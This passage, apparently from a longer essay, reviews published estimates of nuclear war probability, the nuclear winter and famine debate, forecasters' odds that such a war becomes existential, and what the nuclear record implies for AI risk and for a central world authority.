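| 2015 survey | War deadlier than the Second World War | 5–6.8% in 15–25 years | 0.2–0.5% |
| 2022 tournament, experts | A tenth of humanity killed | 8% by 2100 | 0.11% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | A tenth of humanity killed | 4% by 2100 | 0.05% |
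| Williams and colleagues, public | 10 million killed | 10% by 2045 | 0.5% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | 10 million killed | 5% by 2045 | 0.24% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | 10 million killed | 1% by 2045 | 0.05% |

(The range for the 2015 survey reflects two different versions of its result in Williams and colleagues' report.)

Much of the spread arises because the estimates cover different events. Lugar's figure is the highest, but 79 per cent of his respondents thought terrorists would carry out the attack, which leaves roughly 0.5 per cent a year for attacks by governments. Rodriguez's 1.1 per cent for any nuclear war is consistent with the 0.24 per cent that Williams and colleagues' experts gave for a catastrophe, if about one nuclear war in five would kill 10 million people.

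Other differences reflect real disagreement. Experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of five on the same question in 2024. The gap between the survey and Barrett and colleagues' false-alarm model is even larger. The experts' estimate of 0.24 per cent a year covers five rivalries, so Russia and NATO account for perhaps 0.05 or 0.06 per cent. The model's median for inadvertent war alone is about 15 times that, and such a war would very probably kill 10 million people. The survey is more believable here because the model's result depends so heavily on assuming that leaders would often launch on a false alarm.

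In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 1.8 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2050. In 2024 they gave a 1 per cent chance of at least 10 million nuclear deaths by 2045. The annual rate was therefore slightly higher for the far larger disaster. The two groups were not identical and the end date had changed, but people seem to choose a small number for "nuclear disaster" without much regard to its size. A difference between annual estimates of 0.05 and 0.1 per cent therefore means little.

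### Can anyone forecast this?

Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to examine how well methods for analysing nuclear risk work. Their 2023 report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism*, reviewed the methods but gave no probability of its own. Because direct evidence is scarce, every method depends heavily on expert judgement, which nobody can check in the usual way by comparing it with a record of outcomes.

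Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were mostly settled within months, but the forecasts for 2045 will barely be testable even in 2045. The superforecasters gave a 99 per cent chance that no catastrophe would happen by then, and the experts gave 95 per cent, so if none happens, their records will be almost equally good. At these annual rates, it would take about 1,500 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour the superforecasters by 20 to 1.

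Agreement between estimates is also weaker evidence than it seems. Barrett and colleagues note that their median is close to Hellman's 1 per cent, but they took their rate of crises from him. They also used Lugar's survey for the chance of nuclear terrorism. Experts read the same histories of the same few crises, so an error in those histories would affect all their forecasts.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) tested whether people agree more when the question is specific. In three workshops, 36 experts considered imagined crises in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China, each beginning with 25 deaths. They estimated the chance of each further step, such as 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert, nuclear use in the region and an attack on an American state. Their estimates still differed enormously. The pilot study also cites eight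 forecasters with excellent records who estimated in March 2022 the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon in London over the following month. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest.

Carnegie's researchers think the method mainly exposed existing disagreements, such as whether a nuclear alert usually comes before or after heavy casualties, and whether anyone could control a war after the first nuclear explosion. Their results suggested that governments should work harder on two neglected problems, avoiding nuclear alerts and stopping escalation after a first use.

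Refusing to give numbers would not remove the guesswork. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the Bay of Pigs invasion a 30 per cent chance of success but told Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean the odds were good. Governments already act on numerical estimates. Antony Blinken, the former Secretary of State, said in 2025 that concern about nuclear use was one reason the United States had hesitated to send long-range weapons to Ukraine, even if the chance had only risen "from 5 to 15 per cent". When an estimate is given as a number, other people can at least ask what event and period it covers, and which step in the reasoning they would change.

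## What the record implies for a world with or without a central authority

Most forecasters of nuclear risk have estimated the chance of a war, or of ten million deaths. An existential catastrophe would be far worse than either, so judging whether independent states can manage existential hazards also requires estimating how likely a large nuclear war is to end in extinction or permanent collapse. The past eighty years provide no data on that likelihood because no such war has occurred.

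### How a war could starve people far from the bombs

Blast, burns and fallout would kill people mainly in the countries under attack. The main danger to everyone else is *nuclear winter*, years of cold and dim light under a layer of smoke. Burning cities give off black smoke, and a hot enough fire can carry it into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out. Sunlight then heats the smoke and lifts it further. The smoke stays up for years, and crops fail even in countries that were not attacked.

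In *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, Robock, Xia and Mian (2026) set out the case for expecting the worst. If a war between India and Pakistan put 5 million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere, world production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans would fall by about 12 per cent in the first year. About six billion people would starve if a war between the United States and Russia put up 150 million tonnes.

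The figure of six billion assumes that all international food trade stops. Each country then feeds as many people as it can on the least food that keeps them active, and the rest starve. Some other assumptions are optimistic, since people stop wasting food, eat half their livestock in the first year and eat animal feed themselves. The calculation leaves out fallout, extra ultraviolet light, and the loss of fertilizer, transport and public order, all of which would add deaths.

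The same smoke might kill far fewer people if trade continued and food production adapted quickly. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, describes a 2024 study in which these measures prevented many of the famine deaths, and potentially all of them. People would move hardy crops to warmer regions, farm seaweed, build greenhouses and grow microbes in tanks for protein. Jehn works with a group that promotes such foods, so he has some reason to favor the result. He also says that the main obstacles are trade and cooperation. The precedent is poor, since governments restricted rice exports in 2007 and 2008 over a far smaller shortage.

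### The dispute over smoke

Scientists mostly agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the whole planet, but they disagree about whether a nuclear war would put it there. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) shows that they divide largely by employer. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe effects, while those at Los Alamos and Livermore, which design American nuclear weapons, have generally doubted them.

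A Los Alamos team found in 2018 that a war between India and Pakistan would send little soot into the stratosphere. A commenter on the forum post *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter* points out that the team looked only at fission-size weapons, which are much smaller than most American and Russian warheads. The team also simulated dry air. In 2022 Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps found that moisture matters a great deal, because water vapour releases heat as it condenses and so pushes the smoke higher. Their result weakens the Los Alamos estimate of how high smoke would rise, but not the team's finding that firestorms would seldom form.

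Each side questions the other's motives. Ross notes that the weapons laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear policy. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, suspects that some scientists and campaigners talk of extinction because they think it makes a better argument for disarmament. Both may be right, but neither point helps estimate how much of a modern city would burn. Jehn more usefully complains that outsiders cannot easily get the Los Alamos data and code, and that many of the university studies rely on the same few climate simulations.

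The National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) after Congress asked for an independent review. The committee did no modelling of its own and gave no death toll. It concluded that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the choice of targets to the supply of food, and is especially large for fires and human behaviour. It also found that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than states now have. The largest of the committee's four scenarios uses 2,000 warheads. Lili Xia's 2022 study of famine assumed 4,400 for the case with 150 million tonnes of smoke, so its estimate of six billion deaths is for a war more than twice as large as the committee's largest. A United Nations panel should report on the same questions in 2027.

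### From famine to extinction

If six billion people starved, roughly two billion would still be alive. Scouras concludes that humans would survive to repopulate the earth in every credible scenario. He lists earlier fears that faded on closer study. In 1942 physicists wondered whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, in the 1950s people expected fallout to poison every continent, and in the 1970s they worried about the ozone layer. That history justifies some scepticism about the next proposed mechanism for extinction, but it can't disprove the mechanism.

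Scouras's argument also addresses only extinction. An existential catastrophe includes a collapse that the survivors never reverse, and he accepts that a nuclear war could set civilization back centuries. Nobody has seen a modern society try to recover from losing three-quarters of its people. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans in a few years, and their cities and kingdoms survived, but it left their buildings and farmland intact.

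Some people who work on the subject expect worse. Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki and is co-deputy chair of the United Nations panel, told reporters he hoped to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Japan Times. François Diaz-Maurin, an editor at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, says in Scientific American's *Will Humans Ever Go Extinct?* that an all-out war could easily destroy humanity. The published famine estimates support neither statement, but they do not quite rule out extinction because, as Jehn notes, most of the climate simulations stop after 15 to 20 years.

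Forecasters have put numbers on this step indirectly. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and for the chance that they would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. Dividing each group's median answer to the second question by its median answer to the first gives a rough chance that such a disaster would go on to become extinction:

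| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear specialists | 2% | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| Specialists in existential risk generally | 3% | 5.5% | 9.7% |
| Public | 25% | 17% | 20% |

The superforecasters' figure rises ninefold between the first column and the last. Either they expected nuclear disasters late in the century to be much deadlier than those of the 2020s, or people do not handle such small probabilities consistently. The sample also included only 13 nuclear specialists. Their answers differed from the superforecasters' by a factor of two on the first question and more than seven on the second, so the institute thinks the two groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about war.

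The best-known estimate is the philosopher Toby Ord's. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe through nuclear war at about 0.1 per cent over the next century. Other estimates that the institute collected, for slightly different outcomes, range from 0.005 to 1.58 per cent.

### Which number matters more

Suppose the chance of a large-scale nuclear war in a century is 20 per cent, which is close to what 0.24 per cent a year adds up to. If one such war in 100 would be existential, the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war in that century is 0.20 × 0.01, or 0.2 per cent. The table shows the results for other values of both numbers.

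| Chance of a large-scale war in a century | If 0.01% of such wars are existential | If 1% are | If 10% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0005% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 0.002% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 60% | 0.006% | 0.6% | 6% |

The rows cover most of the annual estimates of the chance of war, from 0.05 to about 1 per cent. Moving from the top row to the bottom multiplies the result by 12, while moving from the left column to the right multiplies it by 1,000, so severity accounts for most of the uncertainty. A 20 per cent chance of war can also rise at most fivefold, whereas a severity estimate of 1 per cent could rise a hundredfold.

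The crises, false alarms and treaties since 1945 are evidence about the chance of war, the less uncertain of the two numbers. Halving either the chance of war or the chance that humanity would not survive one halves the overall risk, but governments have far more practice at preventing war.

### A warning, a reassurance, or very little

People who accept the same history disagree about what it shows. Buck Shlegeris (2020) described two camps among people who work on existential risk in *How good is humanity at coordination?* His own camp takes the history as a warning, citing the near misses and reckless projects such as the Soviet "dead hand", a system for ordering retaliation after an attack had killed the country's leaders. The other camp is reassured that nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, which is the best possible outcome. Shlegeris, who works on the safety of artificial intelligence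 (AI), raised the question because people apply their answer to AI too. He wrote that his camp tends to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 40 to 80 per cent, and the other camp at 1 to 10 per cent.

Shlegeris imagined the two camps betting against each other in 1945. He thinks he would have lost a bet on the number of weapons that states would use, since he might have given non-use only a 30 per cent chance. But he thinks he would have won most bets on whether governments would behave recklessly. He might have given a typical reckless act a 30 per cent chance, and the optimists 5 per cent. If the optimists gave non-use a 90 per cent chance, then non-use favours them by 3 to 1, and each reckless act favours him by 6 to 1. Non-use and two reckless acts together would favour him by 12 to 1, provided that the acts are independent.

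Someone who thought that governments are as reckless as Shlegeris says, but that something usually stops the recklessness from ending in disaster, would have predicted the record better than either Shlegeris or the optimists. That person would have matched Shlegeris on the reckless acts and the optimists on non-use. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued along these lines in reply. He thinks the lack of really bad failures implies a "filter" that makes them unlikely, even if nobody knows what it is. A theory that someone proposes after seeing the results will fit them, so the filter needs other support. There is some evidence for it in particular incidents where officers checked a warning against a second sensor or leaders delayed a reprisal.

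Shah applies his view mainly to accidents, because everyone wants to avoid them, which isn't true of wars. His strongest example against the optimists is the Second World War, which he says killed about 2 per cent of humanity. Nuclear crises are hard to classify as either accidents or wars, because an accident is most dangerous when someone is already threatening war.

Another participant, Vaniver, saw an underlying disagreement about whether people take more care as the stakes rise. The optimists think they do. If humanity is instead like a toddler, the harm it suffers depends on how dangerous its surroundings are. The nuclear record contains evidence for both views. Kennedy and Khrushchev became much more cautious as war came closer. But the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air for years despite repeated crashes, and both superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads. High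 stakes seem to have improved leaders' decisions in an emergency more than they improved routine care.

In further replies under *How good is humanity at coordination?*, commenters dispute how well governments coordinated. Davidmanheim lists the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the SALT agreements, inspections, and the countries that gave up weapons or programmes. He thinks Shlegeris would have won a yearly bet against such steps in many years but not all, so the record is less lopsided than Shlegeris claims. ryan_b thinks people are good at forming groups to cooperate but that the groups decay, and predicted in 2020 that nuclear safety would decay too. The end of New START fits that prediction, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty fits it less well, because its members made it permanent after 25 years and later gave inspectors more power.

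One could also conclude very little from the nuclear record. Nuclear weapons are one technology that has existed for one human lifetime, and for most of that time two governments owned nearly all of them. As evidence of how independent states manage dangerous technologies in general, 77 years with rival nuclear powers are closer to one trial than to 77. Laplace's rule, applied to one success in one trial, raises the estimated chance of success with the next technology from a half to two-thirds. Even this small increase assumes that the next technology resembles nuclear weapons.

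Shah's reasoning about AI shows that people judge the risk on more than the nuclear record. He starts from a chance of about 0.1 per cent that an accident with any given powerful technology would cause human extinction. Arguments about AI and about how people would respond to it raise his figure to about 10 per cent, a hundredfold increase in the odds. Reaching 50 per cent would take a thousandfold increase from the starting odds, and he doubts that examples of past mismanagement are strong enough evidence for that.

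### What made nuclear weapons easier to control

Nuclear weapons have several features that helped governments contain them. A state needs fissile material to build one, and for decades making it required large plants that satellites could photograph and inspectors could visit. Nine governments have nuclear weapons, few enough for each to watch the others. These governments also have cities to lose and leaders who want to survive, so the threat of retaliation can deter them.

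In the nuclear record, control was worse where these features were weaker, which suggests that they mattered. Iraq hid its enrichment plants from inspectors for years, and A. Q. Khan's private network evaded export rules written with governments in mind. Other features made nuclear weapons harder to manage. Missiles arrive within half an hour, and whoever strikes first gains an advantage when arsenals are vulnerable. A technology that caused harm slowly would leave more time to correct mistakes.

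Biological weapons, which Shlegeris also mentions, have been controlled much less well than nuclear weapons, as one would expect when their raw material can reproduce and the equipment also makes vaccines. The 1972 convention that bans them has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly expanded its weapons programme, and in 1979 anthrax from a military plant at Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. In 2001 letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI blamed a scientist at an American army laboratory, and no threat of retaliation against a country could have deterred him. Biological weapons show that a poorly controlled technology can still go decades without a catastrophe, in this case perhaps because armies found the weapons hard to aim and of little use.

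"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (Bostrom, 2019) describes an extreme case in which the features that made nuclear weapons controllable are missing. In this thought experiment, called "easy nukes", physicists discover that anyone can release the energy of an atomic bomb by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Governments would have no scarce material to guard and no plants to inspect. If one adult in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 6,000 such people, and some would not mind dying. Deterrence between governments would be almost irrelevant. Bostrom concludes that civilization would survive only with extremely effective policing of individuals and some way to make every country carry it out. The argument is sound for the world he describes, but it depends on the weapon being that easy to make, and real nuclear weapons never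 have been.

The number of owners matters even if all of them are governments. Nonproliferation has held the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, which is a good result when each owner adds a modest risk. But suppose each owner of a technology had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of ending civilization by mistake. Nine owners would have a 59 per cent chance of at least one such mistake in a century. A single owner would still have a chance of nearly 10 per cent, so giving the technology to a central authority would reduce the risk but would not make it safe.

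### What a central authority would have to beat

The case for a central authority depends on whether it would carry less total risk than leaving nuclear weapons with independent states. That total includes the danger of creating the authority (possibly by war), the chance that it later breaks down or that its rulers abuse it, and whatever nuclear risk remains.

The example put the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.2 per cent a century. A permanent world tyranny might be as great a loss as an irreversible collapse. If so, an authority that abolished nuclear war would still increase existential risk if it had more than a 0.2 per cent chance per century of becoming such a tyranny. The economist Bryan Caplan, in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government arising in the next thousand years and lasting at least another thousand.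 That is about 0.5 per cent a century, for a world that may or may not set up an authority on purpose. It is only a guess, but even a risk that small from an authority would outweigh the benefit of abolishing nuclear war.

The comparison changes if the measure is expected deaths. A 20 per cent chance per century of a war that kills a billion people is an expected loss of 200 million lives a century, and preventing such a war would justify accepting considerable dangers. The nuclear argument for an authority is therefore stronger for people who mainly want to save lives than for people who mainly want to prevent extinction, unless far more than one in 100 large wars would be existential. The argument would also be stronger if the same authority controlled other technologies with a higher existential risk, but the nuclear record cannot show how high that risk is.

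An authority could also fail after a good start. In a 2009 essay, Thomas Schelling pointed out that people would still know how to make nuclear weapons after abolishing them. A dozen countries might keep plans to rebuild quickly, and in a crisis each would fear that another would finish first. To prevent that race, the authority would have to be stronger than any state, which would make it dangerous in the wrong hands. The planners of 1946 avoided this problem only by proposing an agency that could warn of a violation but not stop one.

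Nobody has ever run a central authority over nuclear weapons, so the record contains many failures by independent states and none by a central authority. Evidence about how one would perform has to come from elsewhere. Strong governments usually keep their citizens from killing each other on a large scale, which supports the case for a central authority. But governments that nobody could check have also caused disasters as large as some nuclear wars would be, such as the famine in China around 1960, which killed tens of millions. The closest nuclear example is the inspection of Iraq after 1991. It worked for several years, but the inspectors relied on outside powers to enforce their demands, and those powers could also have called them off. A world authority would have no outside power to enforce its demands or call off its inspectors.
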